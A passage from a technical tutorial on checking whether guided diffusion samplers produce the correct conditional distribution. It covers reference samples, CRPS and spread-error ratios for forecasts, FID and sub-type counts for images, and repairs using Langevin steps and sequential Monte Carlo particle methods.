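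HARPOON's guidance, applied to a weaker variant of DiffLTM, scored below both the particle sampler and a model trained on conditions from the start. It still scored below them when Bhatt and colleagues applied it to their strongest base model, and the ranking was the same across datasets and scores.

They also checked the relation between schooling and pay, which matters to people who use the data. They fitted a standard equation from labour economics, which predicts the logarithm of wages from schooling and work experience, to real and generated rows. In the whole table, a further year of schooling goes with about 14% higher pay. Among people who report speaking no English, about 1% of the rows, the figure is 1.5%. The generated rows for this group gave 1.4% with the model trained on conditions and 1.2% with the particle sampler. A model that had learned only the general pattern would have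 given something close to 14%.

If a rare group makes up 1% of the condition, a guided sample of 5,000 rows contains about 50 of its members, and a ten-bin histogram of those rows has a floor of 0.24. Fifty rows are enough to check whether the group is roughly the right size, but not whether its records are right. To check the records, the user has to add the group to the condition and generate a separate sample. The rejection reference for that sample needs about a hundred times as many draws.

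When few training rows meet the condition, the model may also copy them, and copied rows can pass every histogram check. Bhatt and colleagues measure the distance from each generated row to the nearest training row, then divide the median by the same median for real rows the model has not seen. A ratio well below 1 suggests copying. On a survey table for predicting whether people move house, TabCascade's ratio was 0.84, while the ratios for the other three models they tested were all slightly above 1.

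### A checklist for tables

1. Draw two reference samples and one guided sample of the same size, and compute the noise floor separately for each column.
2. Compare every column, including those the rule does not mention.
3. Compare the share of rows that meet the rule with the share in the reference. With a soft rule, the target is below 100%.
4. For an "A or B" rule, compare the share of rows in each branch.
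5. Compare pairs of columns on a coarse grid, and fit one relation that experts in the field would recognise.
6. Generate a separate sample for each small group that matters.
7. Measure the distance to the nearest training row.

### Epidemic curves with fixed points

If the data come from a simulator, the simulator can supply the reference. Scassola and colleagues trained a diffusion model on simulated epidemics in a population of 100 over 30 time steps. Each record gives the numbers of susceptible and infected people at every step, and everyone else has recovered. They then fixed the counts at 95 susceptible and 5 infected people at the start, and 30 susceptible people at step 25.

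One study compared 5,000 guided curves with more than 50,000 simulated epidemics selected by rejection sampling. The guided curves missed the fixed values by less than 0.19 people on average. The median histogram distance across the time steps was 0.11 for susceptible and 0.13 for infected people, against a floor of 0.04. Comparing unguided curves with ordinary runs of the simulator would show how much of the gap comes from the diffusion model.

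Universal guidance with all three parts had an average distance of 0.47 and a largest distance of 1.0. At the time step with the largest distance, no guided curve shared a bin with any reference curve. The guided values may still have been close, because at a step where the rule fixes the value, all the correct curves fall into one bin and a sampler that is off by one bin scores 1.0. The Wasserstein distance is a better choice at such steps because it measures how far off the values are. The forward step again did well. Combined with Langevin steps, it averaged 0.107, better than the 0.129 of Scassola and colleagues' own guidance on the same model.

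A second experiment capped the number of people infected at any time at 20, and 99 of 100 guided curves stayed within that limit. With 100 curves, a 20-bin histogram has a floor of 0.25, so this experiment can show only that the condition holds.

Rejection can work with fixed values here because the simulator counts whole people, so some runs hit a target of 30 exactly. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, no run would match exactly. The user must accept values within a tolerance, and the sampler must target the same tolerance, or the accepted runs and the sampler's output will differ even if the sampler is correct.

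### Scoring a forecast against one outcome

Real forecasts have no simulator to supply thousands of correct futures. Tomorrow's electricity demand happens once. The usual score for this case is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a set of sampled forecasts x₁, …, x_S with the value y that occurred:

CRPS = (1/S) Σ |xₛ − y| − (1/(2S²)) Σ Σ |xₛ − xᵣ|

The first term is the average distance from the samples to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two samples, and subtracting it offsets part of the penalty for a spread-out forecast. If the samples are 0, 1 and 2 degrees and the outcome is 1, the score is 0.67 − 0.44 = 0.22. Lower is better, and the score has the same unit as the data. If all the samples are equal, CRPS is the absolute error.

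The average CRPS over many outcomes is lowest when the samples follow the true conditional distribution. The excess over this minimum equals the squared difference between the cumulative distributions of the samples and the true conditional, integrated over all values.

The Gaussian example shows how CRPS behaves. The thermometer reads 2, and the true temperature is distributed as N(1, 0.5). The last column is the standard deviation of the samples (the spread) divided by the root-mean-square error of their mean.

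| Sampler | Output | Average CRPS | Spread divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact guidance | N(1, 0.5) | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Guidance scale 0.5, ODE | N(0.56, 0.71) | 0.47 | 1.01 |
| Posterior-mean approximation, ODE | N(1.45, 0.37) | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| No guidance | N(0, 1) | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Guidance scale 3, ODE | N(2, 0.125) | 0.88 | 0.29 |

CRPS ranks the five samplers sensibly, and strong guidance scores worse than no guidance. But even the perfect sampler scores 0.40, because the temperature is uncertain. With real data we don't know the lowest possible score, so we can't tell from a CRPS of 0.49 alone whether a forecast is nearly perfect or 20% worse than it could be. A reference sample is therefore better for judging a single forecaster, though CRPS is good for comparing several.

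The formula above includes each sample's zero distance to itself, which raises the score when the number of samples S is small. In the Gaussian example, ten samples from the exact distribution score 0.44 on average, and a hundred score 0.403. A fair comparison therefore uses the same number of samples for each method.

### Spread, error and a scale below 1

The ratio in the table's last column is the spread-error check, which weather forecasters call the spread-skill ratio. For a large, correct ensemble (a set of forecasts from one starting point), the ratio is 1 when averaged over many forecasts. A value below 1 means the forecasts agree with one another more than they should.

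A ratio near 1 doesn't imply a good forecast. At scale 0.5 the ratio is 1.01 only because two errors happen to balance, a mean that is too low and a spread that is too wide. Averaged over all possible readings, the unguided sampler also has a ratio of exactly 1, although it doesn't use the thermometer reading. CRPS does distinguish the unguided sampler, which scores 0.56 on average over all readings, from exact guidance, which scores 0.40.

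The most direct use of this check to choose a guidance scale comes from climate research. In *Long-Range Distillation*, Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on about 11,000 years of simulated climate to forecast a week, a month or a season ahead in one step. They used classifier-free guidance with a weight equivalent to γ here, and proposed lowering the weight below 1 to widen an overconfident ensemble.

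Martin and colleagues tested this on forecasts of the height of a pressure level seven days ahead, with 32 forecasts from each of more than 400 starting dates, and scored them against a simulation the model had not seen. At scale 0, the spread was close to that of the ordinary climate. It shrank steadily as the scale rose, and above 1 the error grew. The lowest CRPS came at scale 1, where the ratio was also close to 1, so they kept that value for the rest of the study. They note that a finer search between 0.5 and 1 would have helped. The experiment supports scale 1 for a model trained well on the condition. It shows that a smaller scale widens an ensemble, but not that this improves the forecast.

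In the Gaussian example, reducing the scale from 1 to 0.5 raises the variance from 0.5 to 0.71, but it also moves the mean from 1 to 0.56, back towards the usual temperature. A forecaster who uses a small scale to widen a narrow ensemble should therefore check the mean as well as the spread.

### Errors in whole curves

CRPS and the spread-error ratio usually evaluate forecasts one time step at a time. Suppose the deviation of demand from normal follows N(0, 1) at each of 24 hours, and any two hours have a correlation of 0.9 because a cold day tends to be cold throughout. A sampler that gets each hour's distribution right but draws the hours independently has a perfect score at every step. Now suppose a power line overloads if the day's average demand is more than one hourly standard deviation above normal. The true probability of an overload is about 15%, but in the sampler's forecasts it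 is about one in two million.

The simplest remedy is to apply the same scores to summaries of the whole curve, such as the daily total, the peak, the hour of the peak and the largest jump between neighbouring hours. Forecasters do something similar for several linked series when they compute the CRPS of the sum across series. The energy score is more general. It replaces the absolute differences in the CRPS formula with straight-line distances between whole curves. It often changes little when the relations between time steps are wrong, so it doesn't replace the summaries. A classifier trained to tell complete generated windows from real ones can find errors that the summaries miss.

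### How researchers score guided forecasters

Kollovieh and colleagues set a pattern for guided forecasting in 2023 with TSDiff, which trains an unconditional diffusion model on complete windows of a series. To forecast, it guides sampling so that the first part of the generated window agrees with the observed history. The guidance uses the posterior-mean approximation with one scale for all observations. TSDiff and its successors have been scored mainly by CRPS against real outcomes.

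*Quantile-Guided Diffusion for Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (Omari, Khoury and Schuster, 2026) keeps TSDiff's guidance and adds a trained network that feeds it another model's forecasts of the median and other quantiles. With 100 curves drawn per forecast, CRPS fell on all eight benchmarks. The largest drop, from 0.034 to 0.022, was on M4-Hourly, a set of hourly series from a forecasting competition.

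They also point out that CRPS only scores each step separately. For an additional score, they train a simple linear forecaster on real histories paired with generated futures, then test it on real data. By this score, the new method beat TSDiff on six of the eight benchmarks. Results with larger forecasters were more mixed, and a better CRPS did not guarantee more useful curves. On M4-Hourly, where CRPS had improved most, the neural forecaster DeepAR did worse when trained on the new method's curves (0.035) than on TSDiff's (0.025), although the first figure varied a good deal between runs.

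The linear score can't replace a check on totals and peaks, because a linear forecaster learns mainly the average future for each history. It would learn nearly the same thing from the sampler that draws the 24 hours independently.

*DynG-Diff* (Zhang, Ni and Fan, 2026) extends the TSDiff approach to many linked series. A small extra network estimates how reliable each series is at each sampling step and adjusts that series' guidance accordingly. The table shows averages over six datasets and four forecast lengths.

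| Guidance | CRPS | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.538 | 1.002 |
| Equal for all series | 0.340 | 0.560 |
| Adjusted for each series | 0.296 | 0.444 |

Comparing against the unguided model is good practice because guidance can increase error. On weather data, for forecasts 168 steps ahead, the squared error was 1.683 with equal guidance and 0.989 without guidance.

Squared error and CRPS can also move in opposite directions. When Zhang and colleagues added random noise to two of the weather series, the squared error for 96 steps fell by 17% while CRPS rose by 16%. They warn against reading the lower squared error as a benefit of the noise.

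These scores don't test the distribution of whole curves, which matters because of two features of the method. First, Zhang and colleagues tuned the guidance scale separately for each dataset, from 1 for traffic to 5 for solar power. The scale sets how closely the generated history must follow the observed one, so a user can't assume that 1 is the value Bayes' rule gives. Second, each of the 100 curves is guided toward a different quantile of the history, from low to high, so the method itself creates some of the spread. Some curves may therefore be too high or too low throughout, and the CRPS of daily totals would show whether they are.

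### A checklist for time series

1. If a simulator exists, keep the runs that meet the condition as a reference, and compare unguided curves with ordinary runs as well.
2. At steps where the condition fixes a value, measure how far off the curves are in the data's own units.
3. On real data, compute CRPS with the same number of samples for each method, and include the unguided model.
4. Compute the spread-error ratio separately for different kinds of starting point, such as calm and stormy weather.
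5. Repeat both scores for totals, peaks and the largest jumps.
6. Train a classifier to tell whole generated windows from real ones.

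## Checks on images

We can check generated tables one column at a time and forecasts one hour at a time, but a single pixel of an image means very little. A guided sampler could match the brightness histogram of every pixel in a set of dog photographs and still generate hardly any sleeping dogs.

Nobody has a formula for the density of dog photographs, so MCMC and density-based coverage tests can't be used. The probability flow ODE gives the diffusion model's own density, which can't reveal the model's errors. Correct samples are also slow to generate. Jaiswal and Farooque needed 0.326 seconds on a data-centre graphics card for one unguided CIFAR-10 image, which is only 32 pixels wide. Their strictest red-pixel rule accepts about one image in 59, so collecting 1,000 images by rejection sampling takes more than five hours.

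Looking at generated images is a poor way to check their distribution because people judge them one at a time. Someone looking through generated dogs will notice a fifth leg at once, but probably won't notice that only one dog in ten is asleep when three in ten should be. A sampler that draws only typical, well-lit dogs will therefore look good to a viewer, since each image looks right. Scassola and colleagues measured distances for their tables but checked their images by eye, because people often care more about the quality of each image than about the distribution. They left out FID because they had no images from the correct conditional distribution to compare with.

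### Scores computed from image features

FID stands for Fréchet inception distance. To compute it, we run the generated and the real images through Inception-v3, a network trained to name objects in photographs, and keep the 2,048 numbers that it computes for each image just before its final answer. We then summarise each set of images by the mean m and the covariance matrix C of these features:

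FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^(1/2))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. This is a squared Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with those means and covariances. With a single feature it reduces to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s is the standard deviation.

Two samplers can have almost the same FID but make very different errors. In the Gaussian example, with the room's temperature as the only feature, the FID is 1.09 for the unguided sampler, which ignores the thermometer, and 1.13 for the ODE at scale 3, which follows it far too closely. FID also can't distinguish two sets with the same mean and covariance, even if one has two separate groups and the other a single broad one.

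FID also depends on the number of images. A thousand images can't determine the covariance of 2,048 features, so the FID of a small sample is too high even if the sampler is perfect. Jaiswal and Farooque used 1,000 images per run, and their unguided CIFAR-10 model had an FID of 42.5. That figure is comparable only with FIDs computed from the same number of images. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) compares 1,000 generated images of early embryos with 1,000 real ones, and uses the natural variation among real images as its practical target. Its real images come from outside the training set, because an FID against the training data can favour a model that copies that data.

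To compute FID for guided samples, we also have to choose which real images to compare them with. The full FID uses the whole collection, while the class-conditional or constraint-conditional FID uses only real images that meet the condition. When Jaiswal and Farooque increased the scale of guidance towards ships from 0 to 15, the share of ships in their samples rose from 7% to 88%. The conditional FID fell from 140 to 44, but the full FID rose from 42.5 to 139.5. A set consisting almost entirely of ships should be far from a mixed collection, so the full FID can get worse even when the conditioning is correct.

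Dhariwal and Nichol also report precision and recall, which measure separately two errors that FID combines into one number. Both scores use a ball around each image in feature space, with a radius equal to the distance to one of its nearest neighbours in the same set. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the balls around real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside the balls around generated ones.

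To compute the classification accuracy score, we train an ordinary classifier on the generated images, with the requested conditions as labels, and measure its accuracy on real images. According to *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025), this score complements FID, because FID measures how close the whole distributions are, while the score is sensitive to outliers and to images near class boundaries.

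| Score | Guidance errors it detects | Guidance errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional FID | Shifted average, wrong overall spread | Wrong shares of sub-types that Inception barely distinguishes |
| Precision | Images unlike any real one, such as oversaturated colours | Missing sub-types |
| Recall | Missing sub-types | Wrong shares, if every sub-type appears |
| Classification accuracy score | Wrong content, or too little variety to recognise the class | Wrong shares within a class |

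None of these scores reliably detects wrong proportions, which matter most to someone who wants p(x | y). Suppose only ten of 1,000 generated dogs are asleep. Those ten are far from their nearest neighbours, so the balls around them are large and may cover most of the real sleeping dogs, which keeps recall high. A dog detector trained on this set would probably work well too. FID would change, but only as far as Inception's features differ between sleeping and waking dogs. Because Inception was trained to name objects, its features may record little about, for example, which way a dog faces.

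### What happens as the scale rises

Dhariwal and Nichol found that increasing the scale of the classifier's gradient improves fidelity but reduces diversity. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) gives the ImageNet figures for an ordinary noise-dependent classifier. The diffusion model in that paper already received the label, so an added classifier weight of 0.5 corresponds to γ = 1.5.

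| γ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.37 |

FID was lowest at γ = 1.5. With a classifier trained to resist small changes to its input, the lowest FID was lower still, at γ = 2. Bayes' rule gives γ = 1 for both classifiers, so the scale with the lowest FID depends on the networks as well as the condition.

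Ho and Salimans saw the same pattern with classifier-free guidance. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, FID was 1.80 at γ = 1, 1.55 at 1.1 and 26.2 at 5. At 128 by 128 pixels, FID was lowest at γ = 1.3. It was similar at γ = 1 (7.3) and γ = 2 (7.9), but the Inception Score rose from 82 to 298. The Inception Score is high when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the classes are equally common. It doesn't measure variety within a class, and it kept rising up to γ = 5, the largest value tested.

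FID and the Inception Score both rely on classifiers, so Ho and Salimans also asked whether classifier guidance improves these scores only by acting as an adversarial attack on classifiers. Their own method improved both scores without using any classifier's gradient, so an attack isn't necessary for the gain. A particular guiding classifier could still be fooled, so it is safest to score images with a different network from the one that guides them.

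Jaiswal and Farooque's sweep on CIFAR-10 includes a comparison with a rejection sample from the same diffusion model, which image papers usually lack. The table shows results for their squared-error classifier under two rules, and the columns marked FID give the conditional FID.

| Sampler | Enough red pixels | FID | Upper half brighter | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 31.3% | 54.0 | 23.1% | 69.9 |
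| Scale 2 | 97.2% | 48.8 | 99.5% | 39.2 |
| Scale 5 | 100% | 58.2 | 100% | 43.9 |
| Scale 10 | 100% | 75.1 | 100% | 50.0 |
| Scale 15 | 100% | 93.1 | 100% | 52.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 100% | 48.4 | 100% | 42.4 |

From scale 5 upwards, all the images meet the rule, but FID keeps getting worse as the scale increases. At scale 15, the red-pixel images are much further from real red images than the unguided ones are, even though more than two thirds of the unguided images break the rule. The sweep doesn't include scale 1, the only scale at which guidance is meant to sample from the conditional distribution.

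The number of sampling steps can matter more than the guidance scale. At scale 2, cutting the steps from 1,000 to 100 raised the FID of the red-pixel images from 48.8 to 103.9, although 99.5% of the 100-step images met the rule. The unguided FID also rose, from 54.0 to 118.1, so the coarser steps caused the increase and a search over guidance scales would not have fixed it.

### When the images are training data

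When people generate images to train other classifiers, their goal is accuracy on real images, and the best scale depends on how they use the images. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation* (2025) found that scale 2 was best for training a classifier from scratch on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few photographs. For fine-tuning on small generated sets, scale 10 gave higher accuracy than scale 2 on all four datasets tested. The paper suggests that when there are only a few images, each one has to show its class clearly, whereas a large set benefits more from variety.

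In the embryo study, higher guidance scales tended to make FID worse but sometimes improved the classifier trained on the generated images, so the scale with the lowest FID did not always give the best training set.

Images can also be too varied. *LoFT* (2025) computed FID class by class for several methods of generating training images. With each method, a higher FID tended to go with more varied images. Producing more kinds of dog than the real collection contains is as much an error in the distribution as producing too few.

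*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) questions the common assumption that a score which ranks generators well also picks out useful images. It uses each of 16 scores to select images from a generated pool, trains a classifier on each selection, and grades the score by the classifier's performance on real images. Anyone who generates training data could copy this design, but it measures usefulness for one task, not whether the images follow the conditional distribution.

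### Why the lowest FID need not mark the most faithful sampler

If the diffusion model were perfect and the guidance exact, FID would be lowest at scale 1, apart from sampling noise. Real models produce some blurred or confused images, and stronger guidance removes many of them. FID reflects both this gain and the harm to the proportions, so it can improve while the proportions get worse.

Suppose FID used only two unrelated features, sharpness and whether the dog is asleep (1 or 0). At scale 1, the generated dogs are one unit too blurry, with the correct spread, and 30% of them are asleep, as in reality. At scale 2, they are 0.2 units too blurry, but only 10% are asleep.

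| Scale | FID from sharpness | FID from sleep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

Raising the guidance scale from 1 to 2 lowers FID by about 90% but removes two thirds of the sleeping dogs. Scale 2 is better for an illustrator, but scale 1 is better for a shelter that wants to know how often its cameras would film a sleeping dog, even though the images are blurrier.

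The CIFAR-10 results above suggest that this happens in practice. On the brightness rule, guidance at scale 2 had an FID of 39.2, better than the 42.4 for rejection sampling, which is exact. A user who picked the sampler with the lowest FID would therefore not have picked the exact one. Part of the difference may be chance, because FID varied by up to 2 between runs and there was only one rejection sample. Guidance may also have pushed the images towards real ones in ways that happened to offset the model's errors.

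The FID of samples drawn by rejection is a better target than the lowest FID in a sweep over guidance scales. A guided sampler with a much lower FID than the rejection samples is probably compensating for the diffusion model's errors, and one with a much higher FID has a guidance error.

### Pairs of digits that sum to ten

Counting is a simpler way to find wrong proportions, as an experiment by Scassola and colleagues shows. They used a diffusion model of MNIST handwritten digits to generate pairs of images, guided so that the two digits would sum to ten. The condition joined nine ordered pairs with "or": 1 and 9, 2 and 8, and so on up to 9 and 1. A classifier trained on clean digits supplied the probability of each digit. They guided sampling with the faded-in clean gradient, followed by 10 Langevin steps.

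About 96% of the generated pairs summed to ten according to the classifier's labels, but all of those were 2 with 8 or 4 with 6.

The ten digits are about equally common in MNIST, so each of the nine ordered combinations should make up about a ninth of the pairs. If order is ignored, 1 with 9, 2 with 8, 3 with 7 and 4 with 6 should each make up about 22%, and 5 with 5 about 11%. The pairs that never appeared should have made up 56% of the sample, so the histogram distance over the combinations is at least 0.56. The distance between two correct samples of 500 pairs each would be about 0.07.

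The test doesn't need many images. With a correct sampler, the chance that ten pairs in a row are all either 2 with 8 or 4 with 6 is about 3 in 10,000.

Universal guidance did much better. With its forward step, which gives the classifier the model's average guess of the clean image, every pair summed to ten and all the combinations appeared. Adding the backward search and self-recurrence hardly changed the results. The forward step had made little difference on the wine table. This is probably because a rule such as "alcohol of at least 11" still makes sense for a noisy row, whereas a digit classifier trained only on clean digits gives nearly arbitrary outputs for noise. If those outputs favour a few digits, the guidance can commit every pair to the same few branches of the "or" early in sampling. The forward step avoids this because it makes the classifier's input look more like a digit.

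All the combinations appeared, but not necessarily in the right proportions. A sampler that drew 2 with 8 for 90% of its pairs and a few of every other kind would also produce them all. Counting each combination and comparing the counts with those from real images would show whether the proportions are right. About 9% of random pairs of real MNIST images sum to ten, so a short program can build the reference set by pairing test images at random and keeping the pairs that do.

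The classifier's labels in this experiment also couldn't identify invalid digits, because the classifier had to assign every image to one of the ten classes. On visual inspection, about 12% of the images from the clean-gradient method weren't valid digits, compared with about 8% for universal guidance. The unconditional model produced about 10% invalid digits, so most of these failures have little to do with guidance.

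In another test, Scassola and colleagues required the digits to be mirror-symmetric, and about 87.5% of the digits that universal guidance produced were ones. Ones should dominate to some extent, because a 1 is often a single straight stroke and is more symmetric than a 4 or a 7, so the high share doesn't by itself show that the sampler collapsed. To tell how common ones should be, we have to take the most symmetric real digits and count the ones among them. The sample was probably small, because 87.5% is 28 out of 32 and the reported share of invalid digits, 15.6%, is 5 out of 32. With 32 images, the true share of ones could be anywhere from about 72% to 95%.

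### A procedure for images

The condition should be one that a program or an existing label can verify on real images. Jaiswal and Farooque's pixel rules are convenient because the same few lines of code select the real images for comparison. Each rule selects between 2,416 and 2,704 of the 10,000 test images. A prompt such as "a ceramic teapot on a wooden table" has no such set of real images. Images generated at scale 1 can then serve as the reference, but comparing against them only shows what a larger scale changes, and they share all the model's errors.

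The next step is to list sub-types that the condition doesn't mention, preferably before looking at any generated images. Dogs, for example, could be asleep or awake, indoors or outdoors, facing left or right, and light or dark in fur. If no useful sub-types come to mind, a clustering algorithm can propose some. Pfrommer and colleagues used clustering for a different purpose. They reduced the images at scale 1 to 32 numbers each and sorted half of them into at most 16 clusters. They then used the same clusters at every other scale and measured on the other half, so the clusters weren't fitted to the images under test.

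Somebody or something has to label the images. Pfrommer and colleagues used a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, and took several precautions that are worth copying:

- For questions about direction, the model could also answer "no clear direction", so it didn't have to guess.
- It labelled each of these images a second time after mirroring, which cancelled any tendency to answer "left" more often than "right".
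- Only answers that the model clearly preferred to the alternative counted.

The labeller should also label some real images with known sub-types, because its errors would otherwise look like errors of the sampler.

The next step is to count the sub-types in the generated and the real images. With 500 images, a share of 30% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a drop to 20% is easy to detect. A sub-type with a correct share of 1% would have only about five images, so a sampler that had lost it completely would be hard to tell from one that produced few by chance. Pfrommer and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only prompts whose less common sub-type made up at least 15% of the images at scale 1. Their results therefore don't cover the rare sub-types, which may worry users most.

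Even when each sub-type has the correct share, the images within it can be too alike. One way to check the spread is to divide the average distance in feature space between two random generated images by the same average for real images that meet the condition. The ratio should be 1. A lower ratio means the generated images vary too little, and a higher ratio means they vary too much. In the Gaussian example, where distance is measured in temperature instead of image features, the ODE at scale 3 has a ratio of 0.5. The features should come from a network that was not used for guidance.

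These checks are worth repeating at several guidance scales, including 0 and 1, with satisfaction, conditional FID and the share of each sub-type plotted together against the scale. If the shares are right at scale 1 but drift as the scale rises while FID improves, the user has to choose between accurate shares and better FID. Shares that are already wrong at scale 1 suggest a problem with the classifier, the sampling steps or the diffusion model, and a rejection sample can show whether the diffusion model is the cause.

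Using the same starting noise at every scale makes small changes easier to detect. Pfrommer and colleagues drew 512 starting noises per prompt and reused them at scales 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12. Suppose that between scales 1 and 12, 60 of the 512 images switch from left-facing to right-facing and 20 switch the other way. McNemar's test compares these two counts. If the scale had no effect on direction, switches would be equally likely either way, and a split this uneven would occur about once in 100,000 attempts. The share of right-facing images has risen by only 8 percentage points, and with two independent sets of 512 images, a rise this large would occur by chance about once in 80 attempts. The main chart from Pfrommer and colleagues shows the five prompts with the largest increases, so it doesn't show how large the drift typically is.

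The paired images are also worth viewing in a grid, with one column for each starting noise and one row for each scale. If the sampler adds randomness at every step, the images in a column must share those random numbers too. Exact guidance keeps different starts apart, as the ODE does in the Gaussian example, so a row in which many columns show nearly the same picture is a warning sign. Jaiswal and Farooque's grid for the brightness rule has such a row. When every gradient was rescaled to the same length, the images became aircraft over dark ground whatever noise they started from, and all of them met the rule.

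## Correcting the sampler when a check fails

Some failures need no special method. If the unguided sampler also fails at the same number of steps, the remedy is to use more steps. If the guidance scale is not 1, it should return to 1 before anything else changes. The methods below are for errors that remain after these fixes. They are listed roughly in order of increasing computation, although a rare condition or a slow model can change the order.

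### Langevin steps at zero noise

Guidance errors mostly arise at noisy points, because the guidance term is known exactly on clean data. The repair that takes the least compute is therefore to finish sampling as usual and then take the Langevin steps described earlier, which add noise of variance 2ε at step size ε. With small enough steps and enough of them, the samples follow the target distribution wherever they started.

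In the Gaussian example, the guided score on clean data is 2(1 − x). Each step multiplies the error in the mean by 1 − 2ε, so after a total step time τ (the number of steps times ε) the error is multiplied by about exp(−2τ). Reducing it tenfold takes τ = 1.15, or about 115 steps of size 0.01. The posterior-mean approximation under the ODE gives N(1.45, 0.37), and 115 steps bring that to a mean of about 1.05 and a variance of about 0.50. Larger steps are faster but make the variance too large, because it settles at 0.5/(1 − ε) instead of 0.5. That is 0.505 for ε = 0.01 and 0.556 for ε = 0.1.

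The same Langevin steps can also reach a tilted distribution. Multiplying the classifier's gradient by 3 gives a clean score of 6 − 4x, which is the score of N(1.5, 0.25). These steps therefore correct the overshoot of a sampler run at scale 3, which no constant scale would do.

The broadest direction in the data sets the total time, and the sharpest feature sets the step size, so a hard rule takes many steps. A soft threshold with k = 30 is about 0.03 standard deviations wide, but a step of 0.01 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.14, enough to jump across it. Reducing the noise to the width of the threshold requires steps of about 0.0006, and the tenfold cut then takes about 2,000 of them. This is probably partly why Scassola and colleagues ran thousands of steps on their wine table.

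The repair also relies on the learned score being accurate at almost zero noise. On the epidemic curves, Langevin steps lowered the average histogram distance for all four kinds of guidance that Scassola and colleagues tried, for instance from 0.152 to 0.129 for the clean gradient. On the wines, as shown earlier, the same steps could make a good sample slightly worse. A user can check which case applies by running the steps on unguided samples with the unconditional score. If those samples drift away from the data, the score is not accurate enough for this repair.

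The correction is also slow to move samples between separate groups. Suppose the correct distribution is an equal mixture of N(−4, 1) and N(4, 1), but guidance has put 70% of the samples in the right-hand group. To change groups, a sample has to pass near 0, where the density is about 1,500 times lower than at the peaks. At a step size of 0.01, this takes about 300,000 steps on average, so 2,000 steps lower the right-hand group's share only to about 69.8%. Within each group, the samples look correct after a few hundred steps.

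Scassola and colleagues trained a model on two well-separated normal groups, conditioned it on x ≥ 0, and found the result indistinguishable from rejection sampling. This test can be misleading because the condition removes one of the two groups, so no sample had to cross between them.

Running Langevin steps at higher noise levels, where the groups overlap, would let samples move between them. But this requires the correct guided score at those levels, which is usually what was wrong.

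### Particle methods

Sequential Monte Carlo can change the share of samples in each group. It runs many samples, called particles, together and gives each a weight that accounts for the guidance error so far. It regularly copies particles with large weights and drops those with small ones.

Wu, Trippe and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*, built such a method around the posterior-mean approximation and called it the twisted diffusion sampler. Write ĥ(x) for the approximate probability that a noisy point x will meet the condition, and r for the guided random step. The algorithm is:

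1. Draw N particles from pure noise and give each the weight ĥ(x).
2. Draw N particles from the current set with replacement, in proportion to their weights.
3. Move each particle one guided step, from xₜ to xₜ₋₁.
4. Give each particle the new weight

   w = [p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ) / r(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ)] × [ĥ(xₜ₋₁) / ĥ(xₜ)]

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone, then draw from the finished particles in proportion to their weights.

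The first factor in the weight undoes the effect of the guided step by comparing it with the unguided one. The second is larger when the step raises the estimated probability of the condition. When the weights are multiplied along a whole path, the intermediate values of ĥ cancel, leaving only the clean classifier's value at the finished point. Because of this cancellation, Wu and colleagues can prove that the weighted particles converge to the model's conditional distribution as N grows, however poor ĥ is. A poor ĥ makes the weights uneven, so the user needs more particles. With an exact ĥ and exact conditional steps, all the weights are equal and one particle is enough.

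The method needs a random sampler. Under the ODE, a particle and its copy would follow the same path to the same output.

### Effective sample size and weight collapse

When the weights are uneven, particles with small weights contribute little. The effective sample size (ESS) is the number of equally weighted particles that the set is equivalent to, calculated with the formula used earlier for weighted draws, (Σw)²/Σw².

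Four particles with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size (ESS) of 1.9. Many implementations resample only when the ESS falls below half the number of particles, because each resampling reduces the variety of the particles.

Weights quickly become uneven as a problem grows. In the Gaussian example, weighting unguided draws leaves an effective sample size of 44% of the draws. With ten independent rooms and ten thermometers, that fraction falls to 0.44 to the tenth power, so 10,000 particles have an effective sample size of about 3. Wu and colleagues cite the rule that the number of particles this plain weighting needs grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the conditional and unconditional distributions. That divergence rises from 0.6 for one room to 60 for a hundred rooms, and e⁶⁰ is about 10²⁶.

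Guidance and repeated resampling reduce the problem because each step has to correct only a small error. But resampling also hides the problem, because right afterward every weight is equal and the ESS is N, even if all N particles are copies of the same one.

Kalaivanan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this on a problem with a known answer in *Interacting Particle Guidance for Sampling Reward-Tilted Generative Priors*. The data were mixtures of normal distributions in 256 dimensions, with 128 noisy measurements, and every method used 256 particles. The first three rows of the table show an existing particle method, Feynman–Kac correctors, and the last row shows their own method.

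| Method | ESS as share of N | Error of the mean | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctors, no resampling | 0.006 | 7.59 | 0.876 |
| Correctors, resampling below half | 0.77 | 4.49 | 0.184 |
| Correctors, resampling at every step | 1.00 | 3.69 | 0.148 |
| Interacting particles | not used | 0.84 | 0.012 |

Without resampling, one or two particles out of 256 carried all the weight. Resampling at every step gave a perfect ESS, but the error of the mean was more than four times that of the interacting particles. A low ESS is therefore a reliable warning, but a high ESS is only weak evidence of accuracy. The number of starting particles that still have descendants at the end is more informative.

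### Correcting the guidance scale with weights

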